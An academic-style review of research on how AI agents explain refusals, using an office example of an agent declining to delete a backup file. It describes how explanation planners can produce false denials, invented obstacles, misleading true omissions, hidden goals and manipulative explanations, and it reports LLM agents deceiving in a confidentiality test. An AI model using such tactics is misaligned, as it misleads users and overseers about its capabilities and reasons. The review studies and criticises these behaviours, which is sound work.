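Some years after the robot study, *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared four styles of chatbot refusal: a brief denial with no reason, a factual explanation, an opinionated one, and a diverting reply. One experiment dealt with technical limits and the other with policy restrictions, roughly the difference between "cannot" and "must not". People found the brief denials more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting style.

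In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave 480 people eight questions each and assigned a motive to each question. For example, a request for classic jokes came either from a humorist compiling a book or from someone who wanted to offend people. Participants rated one of five kinds of reply: a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, a redirection to a safer topic, partial compliance or full compliance.

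Every kind of refusal scored worse than full compliance, and flat refusals scored worst. Giving a reason improved ratings somewhat, especially for transparency. Partial compliance did best among the refusals, with less than half the negative effect of a flat refusal on all the positive measures. Zheng and colleagues define partial compliance as a deliberately vague or incomplete reply that appears cooperative and never states that it is a refusal. If the office agent used this style, it might respond to the request to delete B3 with general advice about managing backups. The worker might be less annoyed, but they wouldn't know why B3 was still there, or perhaps even that the agent had refused.

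The best predictor of participants' ratings was how well the reply matched their expectations, while their assigned motive had a negligible effect. This seems to support the idea behind model reconciliation, that decisions need explaining when they conflict with what a person expects. However, participants rated the match after reading the reply, so their answers may partly reflect how much they liked it. They also preferred full compliance when their assigned motive was malicious, so satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a refusal is right.

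Each rating was of a single reply that the researchers had generated in advance. Real refusals come in the middle of a conversation, and *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) treats refusals in mental health support as experiences that develop throughout the conversation. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) concludes from this line of research that users care how a model declines as well as whether it does.

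### False answers and honest-sounding refusals

A flat refusal looks worse compared with a correct answer than with a false one. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested all three kinds of reply in an experiment with 599 people in the United States. Each participant asked what appeared to be a live AI system 18 general questions, such as whether spicy food causes ulcers, and rated the replies from 1 to 5. Participants in one group received no refusals, those in two groups received two each, and those in another two received four each. In every group, the remaining answers were half true and half false.

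The refusals had fixed wording. Half of the groups that received them saw only a statement that the system was unable to answer the question. The other half also saw a reason, either that the system couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. The table gives the average ratings.

| Group | Satisfaction: true answers | Satisfaction: false answers | Satisfaction: refusals | Perceived accuracy: true answers | Perceived accuracy: false answers |
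|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 3.78 | 2.97 | – | 3.98 | 3.06 |
| Two refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 | 3.86 | 3.06 |
| Two refusals, with reasons | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 | 3.89 | 3.05 |
| Four refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 | 3.92 | 3.11 |
| Four refusals, with reasons | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 | 3.91 | 3.16 |

People were much more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. They rated the false answers about 3.1 out of 5 for accuracy, close to the middle of the scale, so they often seem to have thought these answers might be right. The result therefore doesn't mean that they preferred answers they knew to be false. Nobody told them the answers were false until the experiment was over, and nothing depended on the answers. When Nahar and colleagues asked directly whether participants would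 rather have some answer than none, the average response was also in the middle, at 3.03.

Giving reasons raised satisfaction with refusals by 0.68 points when there were two refusals (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.90). With four refusals, the increase was only 0.18 points and could have been due to chance (−0.04 to 0.39). Even the best-rated refusals scored about a point below false answers. Over all 18 replies, the group with two explained refusals was less satisfied than the group with none (3.21 compared with 3.38), but the difference was small (Hedges' g = −0.25, or a quarter of a standard deviation) and barely significant.

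Nahar and colleagues conclude that explanations can't make up for frequent refusals, but repetition could also account for the result. People who received two refusals saw each reason once, while those who received four saw each reason twice, in the same words. In model reconciliation terms, repeating a reason doesn't update the person's model of the agent. An agent that gave a different, specific reason for each of the four refusals might do better. Regardless of how often the agent refused, people who saw explanations ended the session with a less negative view of AI refusals in general, by about a third of a point. Nahar and colleagues describe this part of their analysis as exploratory.

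Refusals did not make people think that the system's other answers were more accurate. Nahar and colleagues had wondered whether a system that sometimes refuses would seem more careful about the answers it does give, and they suggest that users don't automatically take caution as a sign of good judgement. Users would have been wrong to do so in this experiment, because half of the answers were false in every group, whether or not the system sometimes refused.

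Refusals also did not significantly change people's overall opinion of the system, including its competence, trustworthiness and usefulness. The exception was people with a strong need for closure, a psychological measure of how much someone dislikes uncertainty. They rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the ones that did. They were also worse at telling true answers from false ones. Their accuracy ratings for the two differed by 0.72 points, compared with 0.93 for people with a low need for closure. So the users who most prefer a system that always answers may also be the most likely to be misled by it.

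The experiment didn't measure what people then did with the answers. Nahar and colleagues cite earlier research in which users accepted more than half of the answers a chatbot persona had invented. They also warn that training models on users' preferences may teach them to guess when they should refuse. That isn't inevitable, since Zheng and colleagues found that several of the automated scoring models used in training ranked flat refusals highest when the user's motive was malicious.

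The study also shows that a stated reason can increase satisfaction, here by 0.68 points, even when it did not cause the refusal. The two reasons were assigned to the questions by the researchers, who caution against reading them as reports of a model's internal state. The system had neither looked for information nor found a conflict.

### Refusing creative writers

Refusals may be more welcome when people have mixed feelings about using AI. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compliance*, interviewed 22 creative writers as a chatbot refused their ordinary requests, such as outlining a story, continuing a passage or reviewing a draft. The researchers wanted to find out whether a refusal could prompt writers to think about how much they rely on AI.

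Each refusal combined factual, opinionated and diverting content. The chatbot explained that an AI can't do the task as a human would. It argued that asking an AI was inappropriate and described what the writer would miss by doing so. It also suggested three other activities, such as visiting a café to gather details for a setting. The researchers varied the tone from romantic to harshly critical, and in one version the chatbot asked about the writer's motive before refusing.

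The writers generally wanted both a reason and an alternative, but otherwise they disagreed. Those who thought of the AI as a tool preferred the factual part and could find the opinionated part "scolding", while one who wanted a collaborator found it "caring". Some liked being challenged. Many were more willing to accept a refusal to do creative work than a refusal to check grammar or search for facts. Timing also mattered to one writer, who said that a refusal would spoil their enjoyment if they already knew how to do the task.

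Reasons worked when they fitted what the writer already believed about AI and good writing. One participant, who had asked for feedback on a story about a real religion, accepted the refusal because they thought the AI might have steered them towards a story their readers wouldn't like. That refusal drew on a belief the writer already had, whereas model reconciliation involves finding beliefs to correct. An agent that chose its reasons for their appeal could gain acceptance without correcting people's mistaken beliefs about it.

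The chatbot refused because the researchers had instructed it to, not for the factual reason it gave, and the writers had seen it fulfil the same requests earlier in the session. Qin and colleagues measured acceptance as the writers' willingness to reflect on their use of AI, and did not check whether their habits later changed. The sample was small, and the writers were aged 20 to 33 and knew in advance that the chatbot would refuse requests. The study offers a useful range of reactions but can't show how common each one is.

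### Testing reconciliation with a refusal

None of these chatbot experiments tests model reconciliation directly. Nahar and colleagues used the same two reasons for everyone. Zheng and colleagues had a language model write a reason to suit each question, and Qin and colleagues prompted a model to respond to each writer's request. None of the systems estimated what the listener believed about its abilities or rules and chose a reason to correct a mistaken belief. The studies show that people tend to prefer some reason to none, but not whether a reason chosen for a particular listener works better than a generic one.

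The research on unsolvable planning tasks only partly fills this gap, because it recorded which explanations people preferred but did not test whether people understood them. The dialogue study with the household robot Roomie tested comprehension, but its two groups received different amounts of information.

The backup example suggests a more direct test. All participants would start with the worker's mistaken beliefs, except that half would know about the export licence. The agent would give everyone the worker's MCE, which is that there is no second copy and the copy service is down. That should be enough for those who don't know about the licence. Those who do should object that the agent could export the file by hand, until they learn that the file is encrypted.

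The researchers could ask what the agent would do if the service came back, then let participants choose between restarting it, arranging for someone to decrypt the file and giving up. They could record satisfaction separately. Another group should receive the full list of differences, because the robot study gives no clear reason to think that people understand a short explanation better than a complete list when the list has only four items. If the two groups made equally good predictions and choices, the reason to prefer the shorter explanation would be that it takes less time to read.

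## How the same method produces lies and misleading omissions

An explanation is complete if the decision makes sense in the person's updated model, even if the update is false. Suppose that deleting a file requires access to it, that the agent has access to B3, and that the worker knows both things. If the agent says "I have no access to B3", the worker's model no longer contains any way to delete the file, because every route ends with the agent deleting it. An agent that only minimised length would choose this lie because it takes one update, while the shortest true explanation (the MCE) takes two: that there is no second copy and that the copy service is down.

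The lie about access is also more robust than the MCE, which fails if the worker finds out about the export licence. Learning about copies, licences or encryption would not undermine the lie. The worker would have to discover that the agent does have access, perhaps by asking the IT department to grant it.

The 2017 definition rules out this lie with a separate condition that every update must agree with the agent's model. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledged that without this condition, a planner could give "alternative explanations" that it knows are untrue. Besch and colleagues want robots to understand "first-order false beliefs", meaning that another person can be wrong about a fact. An agent can use the same skill to find a false belief to correct or to work out which false belief would be convenient.

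The condition ensures that an explanation is sincere, but not that it is true. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* explicitly assumes that the agent's model is correct, so a statement counts as "false" if it conflicts with what the agent believes. A sincere explanation can therefore be factually wrong if the agent's belief about the copy service is outdated. A true statement can also break the condition. If the IT department had removed the agent's access to B3 without its knowledge, "I have no access to B3" would happen to be true but would still conflict with the agent's belief.

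Sreedharan and colleagues describe a planning assistant, RADAR, that gives people some protection against sincere mistakes by letting them reject individual updates. In their example, RADAR tells a fire commander that the fire chief must be alerted before either rescuers or big engines are deployed. The commander accepts the update about rescuers and rejects the one about engines, and RADAR revises its own model and its plan. The veto works only if the person can recognize the mistake, and the worker probably can't tell whether the agent has access to B3.

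### From false denials to the persuasion process

In *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati remove the honesty condition in stages. They first let the agent deny things its own model contains, such as a capability it has. They call this a "lie of omission", but "false denial" is a clearer name because the agent makes a false statement rather than just staying silent.

In a false denial, the search moves the person's model towards an empty model instead of towards M^R, so it can only remove information. Chakraborti and Kambhampati write that this works only if the person knows more than the MCE would have told them but doesn't yet know everything in the MME, the explanation that no later truth can undo. The worker is in roughly this position if they have heard the MCE and then find the export licence. The agent could truthfully add that B3 is encrypted. It could also deny that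 the licence exists, which would return the worker to the model in which the refusal made sense. Each reply takes one update, so counting updates gives the agent no reason to prefer the true one.

The next stage lets the agent make things up. In a "lie of commission", the agent may move the person's model towards any model that it can build from the entries in M^R and M^H. This makes the search much larger:

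- true explanations: up to 2^d sets of updates, where d is the number of differences between the models
- lies: up to 2^(|M^R| + |M^H|) models, where |M| is the number of entries in a model.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati conclude that telling the truth is computationally easier than lying, as they think it is for people. In the backup example, the four differences give 16 sets of true updates. Suppose the two models also share ten entries. Three of the differences are things that only the worker believes, so M^R has 11 entries and M^H has 13. The limit for lies is then 2¹¹⁺¹³ = 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million. That figure counts the shared entries twice, but even the 14 distinct entries allow 2¹⁴ = 16,384 models.

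The size of the search space offers less protection than one might expect from these numbers, because a search that starts with the smallest changes stops as soon as one works. If the agent's access to B3 is among the shared entries, the search will find a lie of this kind after testing at most 15 models (the worker's current model and 14 single changes to it). A blind search for the MCE could take 11 tests, so finding a lie would hardly be slower.

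An agent can also invent things that neither model contains, such as a legal hold on B3. Chakraborti and Kambhampati suggest borrowing methods from automated storytelling, which use databases of related words to generate plausible new actions. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest using large language models for the same purpose.

The last stage drops the agent's model. Model reconciliation starts from the agent's model, the person's model of the agent, and the decision. Chakraborti and Kambhampati's "persuasion process" starts from only the person's model and the decision, and searches for any update to the person's model that makes the decision seem right. The decision no longer has to be right in the agent's own model. For example, an agent could refuse to delete a file that it could easily delete, perhaps because its operator charges for storage. It could then search for an update that makes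 the refusal look unavoidable, and the worker would receive what looks exactly like an honest explanation.

Developers could end up with such a system unintentionally. Some systems have no explicit model of the user and learn from people's reactions which explanations work. Their explanations may then be "whatever users find to be satisfying" rather than true, as Chakraborti and colleagues point out in a preprint of their survey, *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020).

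### The blocked door

Chakraborti and Kambhampati illustrate these lies with a robot in a damaged building. Its supervisor, Dave, asks for a photo of the swimming pool. The robot plans a detour through the pump room, which puzzles Dave because his blueprint shows a door leading from the engine room towards the pool. The blueprint is out of date, because rubble has blocked some paths and collapsed walls have opened others. The detour is the best route, and the robot can justify it in several ways.

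| Explanation | Updates | Status |
|---|---|---|
| There is rubble in two places | 2 | True, but fails if Dave notices a newly opened path (MCE) |
| There is rubble in a different pair of places | 2 | True, and no later discovery can undo it (MME) |
| There is no door | 1 | False denial |
| Rubble is blocking the door | 1 | Invention |
| There is a Wumpus (a monster from an AI teaching game) | 1 | Invention using something outside both models |

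The two true explanations are equally long, so the robot could have protected its explanation against later discoveries without making it longer. The lie is shorter by one update, or about a sentence, but it leaves Dave with a wrong map. A rescuer who can climb over rubble might need the door that Dave thinks is missing or blocked.

The same lie can be a false denial or an invention, depending on how someone wrote the model. "I have no access to B3" is a false denial if the model lists access as a fact, and an invention if the model lists only blocks on access, because the claim then adds a block that doesn't exist. This difference affects the search but makes no difference to the worker.

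Chakraborti and Kambhampati stress that a developer would have to program such lies deliberately. The one exception they make is for leaving out facts to keep an explanation short, which existing methods already do.

### True explanations that mislead

The MCE leaves the worker with two false beliefs, that there is no export licence and that B3 is unencrypted. The agent relies on the first, because the worker would otherwise think of exporting the file. It leaves the second alone because correcting it isn't necessary to explain the refusal.

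The second belief could still do harm. Suppose the worker clears out old decryption keys the following week. They think B3 is unencrypted, so they delete its key, and the only copy of the file becomes unreadable. This is the kind of loss the agent was trying to prevent when it refused the original request.

Everything the agent said was true, and it didn't create the false belief. Even so, Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that minimal explanations could count as lies by omission, since the agent may be relying on people's false beliefs to simplify what it tells them. Chakraborti and Kambhampati note that people will base later decisions on a model that the agent has only partly corrected. They write that asking questions to find such gaps and then leaving them uncorrected "sounds worrisome" but satisfies all the usual requirements for a good explanation.

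The main defence is that people explain selectively too. Chakraborti and colleagues note that doctors tell patients less than they tell other doctors, and that schools teach Newton's physics before Einstein's. But Newton's laws give nearly correct answers to the problems students face in school, and students usually know there is more to learn. The worker's belief about the encryption is wrong, and they don't know that the agent has left it uncorrected. People may also be less selective than this defence implies, judging by the students who marked every difference on a teammate's map.

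Giving the MME instead of the MCE would have saved the key, but only because the encryption happens to matter to this refusal, so the MME includes it. An MME ensures that later discoveries won't invalidate the explanation, but it does nothing in particular to protect the worker's later decisions. This one still leaves out the licence, so the worker might buy another one or tell a colleague that the office can't export files.

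A more direct remedy would be to choose facts by their consequences. The agent could predict what the worker is likely to do next, work out how they would do it given their updated model, and test that plan in M^R. Deleting the key is harmless in the worker's model but makes B3 unreadable in M^R, so the agent should mention the encryption. The plan may be hard to predict, because an agent that knows only that someone wants to delete a backup may have no reason to think of decryption keys. It could at least prioritize facts that would prevent irreversible mistakes.

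The agent could also offer the full list of differences, for example by saying, "You may be wrong about two other things to do with this file. Would you like to hear them?" The list is easy to compute, and the worker would learn from the offer that the explanation is partial. But people don't always ask for explanations when they need them, and a full list may be very long. Chakraborti and Kambhampati joke about this at the end of their example, when Dave demands the whole truth and the robot is still listing rubble hours later. A sensible compromise would be to volunteer the facts that could prevent serious harm and offer the rest. The worker's list is so short that the agent might as well give all of it.

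### Keeping a secret without lying

Sometimes an agent has a good reason to leave something out, such as a duty of confidentiality. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) tested how language-model agents handle this. In a simulated company, four employees left their agents to decide who would do which task. Two of them, Alice and Carol, had told colleagues in confidence that they wouldn't work with a third, Bob, because he had harassed them. The positions could all be filled only if Alice or Carol worked with Bob, and another agent kept asking for "the actual obstacle".

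An agent representing Alice or Carol could honestly refuse to give a reason, or it could give in and accept the task with Bob. Revealing the real reason would also be honest but would break a confidence. Taraz and colleagues ran the test 70 times with seven open-weight models, which gave them 140 such agents. Of these, 135 tried to avoid Bob:

- 41 made false claims, for example that Alice was well prepared for the other task.
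- 66 made no specific false claim but presented some other true consideration as their reason.
- 28 did not deceive anyone, in most cases because they declined to explain.

Nobody had told the agents to deceive. Even the false claims usually started from something true, such as real past work, and only eight were completely made up.

The honesty condition in model reconciliation would catch the 41 agents that made false claims but not the 66 that gave substitute reasons, because everything those 66 said could be consistent with their models. Catching them requires checking whether the stated reason produced the decision. For example, an agent may say that Alice wants the other task as a chance to learn. If the agent would still avoid Bob after Alice had learned everything the task could teach her, her learning wasn't the real reason.

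Instructions made the agents better at keeping the secret but not more honest. With no instruction about confidentiality, 71% of the agents revealed that their employee wanted to avoid Bob, compared with 1% under the strictest instruction. But the share of agents that did not deceive fell from 38% to 21%. In a further test with 100 agents, Taraz and colleagues added an instruction never to lie on Alice's behalf, which reduced neither false claims nor substitute reasons.

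They caution that all the results come from one scenario, so the rates may not apply elsewhere. The scenario also made honesty difficult. Only 16 of the 70 runs filled every position, and most of the others failed because neither side would give in. Honesty is easier in an ordinary refusal, because the agent can say, "I can't delete B3, and I'm not allowed to tell you why." This explanation is incomplete by the 2017 definition, but the worker knows that and can ask someone with the authority to see the reason.

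### Doing what the person expects

An agent can also mislead people without explaining anything, by acting as they expect. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations for Human-Aware Planning*, built a planner that weighs expected behaviour against explanation. It chooses the plan and explanation that minimise

number of updates + α × (cost of the plan − cost of the best plan),

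with both costs measured in M^R. The designer sets α. If α is zero, the agent chooses the plan that needs the least explanation, however wasteful it is. If α is large, the agent uses its best plan and explains it.

In their search and rescue study, the best plan had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 updates, the compromise had a cost of 8.5 and needed one, and the expected plan had a cost of 16 and needed none. Adding the number of updates to α times the extra cost over the best plan gives totals of 2.5 for the best plan, 1 + 3α for the compromise and 10.5α for the expected plan. The agent would therefore choose the expected plan if α is below about 0.13, the compromise if it is between 0.13 and 0.5, and the best plan if it is above 0.5. These thresholds are only a rough illustration because the averages come from different sets of problems.

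When the agent chooses the expected plan, the person doesn't learn that the models differ. The motive may be harmless. Chakraborti and colleagues imagine a robot that can perform complex new manoeuvres after a software update. To avoid alarming its user, it reveals a few of them and otherwise behaves as before, so the user doesn't yet know everything the robot can do.

Expected behaviour can also hide a different goal. In another version of the swimming pool example, the robot climbs over the rubble and takes the direct route that Dave expects, so he asks no questions. But the robot's real goal is to relax by the pool. Chakraborti and Kambhampati explain that two goals may have the same best plan, so a person can find the robot's behaviour perfectly understandable for the wrong reason.

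It is risky to treat a lack of questions as a sign of success, because people who have been misled don't ask questions either. In the search and rescue study, people asked for explanations less often when a route was the best on their own map. Chakraborti and colleagues had hoped for this drop, but they had only 13 responses for the expected routes.

A person can also expect a refusal for the wrong reason. Suppose a second worker knows that B3 has no second copy and that the copy service is down, but wrongly thinks the office has no export licence. They already expect the agent to refuse, so the shortest explanation contains no updates. The agent says only "no", and the worker orders a licence that the office already has. The agent could prevent this by asking the worker why they think it refused.

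### Attitudes to robots that lie

*(When) Can AI Bots Lie?* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2019) asked 147 people on Mechanical Turk to imagine two teammates searching a building after an earthquake. One group of 49 judged a human who misled another human, a second group of 50 judged a robot that misled a human, and a third group of 48 judged a human who misled a robot.

Each group considered three situations. In the first, one teammate falsely says that an area is clear, to steer the other elsewhere. In the second, one teammate explains a detour by falsely saying that a door is blocked, because listing all the rubble would take longer. In the third, one teammate secretly blocks the other's path so that the other has to open a door the first has no key for. Participants rated each action, then rated it again assuming the other teammate would probably find out.

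Opinions on the false "all clear" were split, with few people neutral and no significant difference between the groups. People were more willing to accept the lie about the door, and about 60% approved when a human told it to a robot. When the lie was likely to be discovered, approval of it disappeared in both groups where the victim was a human, but not where it was a robot. About 60% also approved of blocking a robot's path. Across all the questions, approval was similar whether a human or a robot misled a human, but about ten percentage points higher when a human misled a robot.

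People were therefore most accepting of lies told to robots, which is little evidence of whether they would accept lies from robots. Sreedharan and colleagues nevertheless cite the study as evidence that ordinary users seem open to an agent deceiving people when this is guaranteed to help the team. That reading is generous, because people stopped approving of false explanations to humans when discovery was likely, and workers who hear an agent explain its refusals every day will probably discover some of its lies.

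The study also has weaknesses. The questions stated that the lie would help the team, which nobody can guarantee in reality. The question about the blocked path asked whether it was fine to provide "this untrue information", although nobody in that situation had said anything. The same wording appears in the preprint, *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018). With about 50 people in each group, a ten-point difference could be due to chance.

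One question was about a true explanation that had played no part in the decision. The teammate explains the detour by saying that two parts of the building aren't connected on the upper map, although they never reasoned in those terms. More than half of the first group approved and only 15% objected, and approval was higher in the two groups with a robot. So people may not mind if the stated reason isn't the one behind the decision, as long as it is true. That seems reasonable here, because the missing connection follows from the rubble that did cause the detour. But a true, unrelated reason for a refusal could lead someone to try to fix the wrong problem.

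People may be less willing to lie to an AI for their own benefit than for a team's. In *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025), participants rated lying to a personal AI assistant about one's preferences, to get different recommendations, at 3.89, just below the acceptable range of 4 to 7.

*Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (Rosero, Dula and colleagues, 2024) covers only robots that deceive humans. Each of the 498 participants read one of three stories.

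| What the robot does | Average approval (−100 to 100) | Average deceptiveness (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Tells a woman with Alzheimer's that her dead husband will be home soon | 22.7 | 62.4 |
| Secretly films a guest while cleaning a holiday home | −74.6 | 78.3 |
| Complains of soreness that it can't feel while helping a colleague move a couch | −39.3 | 60.4 |

People generally approved of the lie about the husband, and usually justified it by saying it prevented harm or spared the woman's feelings. The ratings varied widely, though, so many participants must have disapproved. The secret filming was by far the least acceptable, and 58 of the 161 people who read about it said nothing could justify it. Most of them also considered somebody other than the robot deceptive, usually the owner or manager of the property.

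Rosero and colleagues classify the first story as a lie about the outside world, the second as hiding an ability and the third as pretending to have a feeling. "I have no access to B3" would be closest to the second, since it hides something the agent can do. But the stories differ in more than the type of deception. The lie about the husband was meant to protect the person who heard it, while the filming invaded the guest's privacy. People who objected to the second story may have minded the filming more than its concealment. In *Will humans accept robots that can lie?*, a news article about the study, Rosero says that written stories provide only a baseline and that real or simulated interactions would probably reveal more.

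### The comparison with doctors

Chakraborti and Kambhampati take an example from medicine, where people have defended lying to patients for their own good. An ancient Greek text, the Hippocratic *Decorum*, advises doctors to conceal most things from patients because many get worse after hearing bad news. The argument is that the doctor knows more than the patient and can better judge how the truth will affect them. A robot with better sensors and more computing power than its human teammate could be in a similar position.

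The argument depends on the agent correctly predicting the consequences. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that an agent with a faulty sensor or an incomplete calculation could tell a lie that backfires, and that people may judge this more harshly than an honest mistake. An agent might easily miss a consequence like the worker's decryption key.

Medicine has also become less tolerant of deception, partly because patients can't consent to a treatment without knowing its risks. Chakraborti and Kambhampati cite *Chester v Afshar* (2004), in which a surgeon was liable for failing to warn a patient of a 1–2% risk of paralysis. The patient did not have to prove that she would have refused the operation if warned. By that standard, an agent should disclose facts relevant to a person's decision even when it expects the decision to stay the same.

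A patient also depends on the doctor only temporarily, and treatment aims to restore the patient's independence. Chakraborti and Kambhampati note that people's relationships with machines generally lack this feature. An office worker may deal with the same agent for years, and over that time its lies can do what the philosopher Sissela Bok calls "cumulative harm". A placebo, for instance, works only while patients trust their doctors, and that trust is likely to erode once they know that doctors use placebos. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, found that users became more cautious after encountering deceptive information from language models, but came to trust the technology more when they saw advantages in using it.

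Chakraborti and Kambhampati conclude that designers should either avoid deceptive behaviour or get people's consent to it in advance, and that anyone who uses it must show long-term benefits. Advance consent would make it hard to explain refusals convincingly, because a worker who had agreed that the agent might lie about its reasons would have little cause to believe it when it truthfully said that B3 had no second copy.

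## What happens when explanations are chosen to persuade

Suppose the office tests several explanations of why the agent won't delete B3 and keeps the one that leads to the fewest complaints. This procedure doesn't select for truth, even though nobody has told the agent to lie. Whether the result is manipulation depends on how the word is defined, which philosophers disagree about.

### One refusal explained in three ways

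The agent could explain its refusal in any of these ways:

- Neutral: B3 has no second copy and the copy service is down. The office has a licence to export the file by hand, but the encryption prevents it.
- Selective: B3 has no second copy and the copy service is down. The agent leaves out the rest because workers who hear about the encryption tend to ask the IT department to remove it.
- Emotional pressure: The agent gives all four facts, then adds that a considerate colleague wouldn't have asked and that everyone will know whom to blame if the file disappears.

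None of them contains a false statement about B3. The selective version is the worker's MCE, but here the agent uses it to prevent a request rather than to save the worker's time.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) compares the main definitions of manipulation. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The selective explanation fits this definition, because the worker knows that the agent is giving reasons but can't see which ones it has held back. The emotional explanation doesn't fit, because the worker will almost certainly notice the attempt to make them feel guilty.

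Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, thinks this definition gets the emotional case wrong. He borrows an example in which a father who thinks New York is dangerous makes his daughter feel so guilty about a trip there that she cancels it. The father's tactic is obvious, yet it is still manipulation. Klenk also objects that the definition makes manipulation depend too much on the victim. If the worker happened to spot the omission, the agent would not count as having manipulated them, even though it had done the same thing.

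A second group of definitions treats manipulation as trickery. In Robert Noggle's version, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters, and an emotion should suit the situation. The selective explanation fails the standard for attention because it keeps attention off the encryption, which matters a great deal to someone who wants the file gone. The emotional explanation fails the standard for emotions because the guilt is unwarranted, since the worker believed there was a second copy. If they had known that B3 was the only copy, some guilt might have been appropriate.

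Klenk's own definition of manipulation is based on how the manipulator chooses a method. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, but doesn't care whether the chosen method reveals any reasons the person has for doing so. Klenk first called this "careless influence", but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he now prefers "indifference", because "careless" suggests laziness and many manipulators plan meticulously.

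| Definition | Neutral | Selective | Emotional pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | Yes | No |
| Trickery | No | Yes | Yes, if the guilt is unwarranted |
| Indifference to reasons | Only if the agent chose it purely for its effect | Yes | Yes |

Even the neutral explanation is manipulative by Klenk's definition if the agent uses it only because a neutral tone gets the fewest complaints. Another agent could say the same words and be blameless. The difference matters because the first agent will change its explanation as soon as something else works better, though the definition may seem too strict when the worker learns everything they need either way.

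When judging explanations, it seems most practical to combine the definitions and call influence manipulation if it works through false belief, misleading selection or pressure rather than relevant reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such "either-or" definitions don't explain what trickery and pressure have in common, but someone reviewing an agent's explanations can accept that limitation. Manipulation also doesn't have to harm anyone. The worker who feels too guilty to pursue the matter may be better off with B3 intact, but the neutral explanation could have protected the file without making the worker feel guilty.

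### Acceptance and understanding as objectives

Klenk's definition directs attention to what the agent is trying to achieve. An agent that chooses an explanation *e* could aim for either of two things:

acceptance(*e*) = probability that the person accepts the refusal after hearing *e*

understanding(*e*) = accuracy of the person's beliefs about the decision after hearing *e* + quality of what they do next

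The second objective should apply only to explanations that agree with M^R and give the operative reason. It also needs weights to combine accurate beliefs with good decisions, because the two are measured in different units.

Suppose the office gives each of three explanations to 100 workers, then asks them whether the agent would delete B3 if someone decrypted it. The correct answer is yes, because the agent could then export a copy first. The figures below are invented.

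| Explanation | Workers who accept the refusal | Workers who predict the agent correctly |
|---|---|---|
| All four facts | 80 | 90 |
| No second copy, and the service is down | 90 | 15 |
| The law forbids deleting B3 (false) | 97 | 5 |

An agent that maximises acceptance will cite the imaginary law. M^R doesn't appear in the acceptance formula, so a true explanation wins only when it is the most acceptable thing to say. This repeats the persuasion process, except that the agent finds the convincing falsehood by trial and error. If the agent is required to be honest, it can't cite the law, but it then picks the selective explanation, which ten more workers accept than the full one. The full explanation comes out ahead only when explanations are measured by what people end up believing and doing.

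*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes this risk in terms of incentives. A system has an incentive to influence people if changing what they believe or do can improve its score. In the office, the explanation affects the worker's beliefs, which affect whether they complain, and complaints affect the score. Carroll and colleagues argue that systems trained on approval, clicks or viewing time could learn to manipulate people without their designers intending it. This is an argument, not an experimental result, and they acknowledge that a system may never act on an incentive, for example because it has had too little training.

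They also argue that the incentive grows with the period over which the system is scored. A video recommender can't get someone addicted with one suggestion, but it might with hundreds. An agent scored on a single refusal gains only from giving a convincing reason, while one scored over a year could gain by gradually teaching workers not to question it. Because people rate refusals so poorly, an agent has much to gain by making them easier to accept.

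The same incentive could affect how sure an agent sounds. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 people judged factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI response. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most. Very confident responses also shifted beliefs but were less likely to make people switch sides. An agent rewarded when people accept its explanations would therefore have reason to sound moderately confident about the copy service, whether it had checked a minute ago or last week.

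### Steering decisions with a model of the listener

Model reconciliation needs an estimate of what the listener believes. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested what happens when a program uses a model of the listener to steer them. With an AI's help, participants judged whether someone earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, and whether a text was biased or toxic. Along with each recommendation, they saw a score for each feature, such as age or occupation, that supposedly showed how much that feature had contributed to the recommendation.

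Li and Yin first collected decisions from 272 people and trained a small neural network to predict them from the case, the recommendation and the scores. Its accuracy ranged from 65% to 79%, depending on the task. They then began with random scores and adjusted them repeatedly to make the network predict the decision they wanted. In simplified form, they looked for scores *e*′ such that

predicted decision(case, recommendation, *e*′) = target decision,

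with the one condition that the scores, added together, still supported the AI's recommendation. The procedure never consulted the AI that had made the recommendation, so the scores could not be a faithful account of its reasons.

One experiment used deliberately unfair targets. In the income task, for instance, the scores were meant to make people judge men as high earners and women as low earners. In three of the four tasks, people's errors were significantly more unequal between groups when they saw the manipulated scores than when they saw scores from two standard explanation methods. The evidence in the fourth task, toxicity, was marginal.

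Li and Yin also used the method to help people. They set the target to a combination of the AI's answer and a person's independent judgement, which was generally more accurate than either alone. People's accuracy rose significantly in three tasks but didn't rise in the toxicity task, where they already got more than 80% of cases right.

People did not rate the manipulated scores differently from the standard ones for transparency, usefulness or trust in either experiment. Li and Yin conclude that people generally can't detect the manipulation. That may be true, but each participant saw only one kind of explanation, so they had nothing to compare it with.

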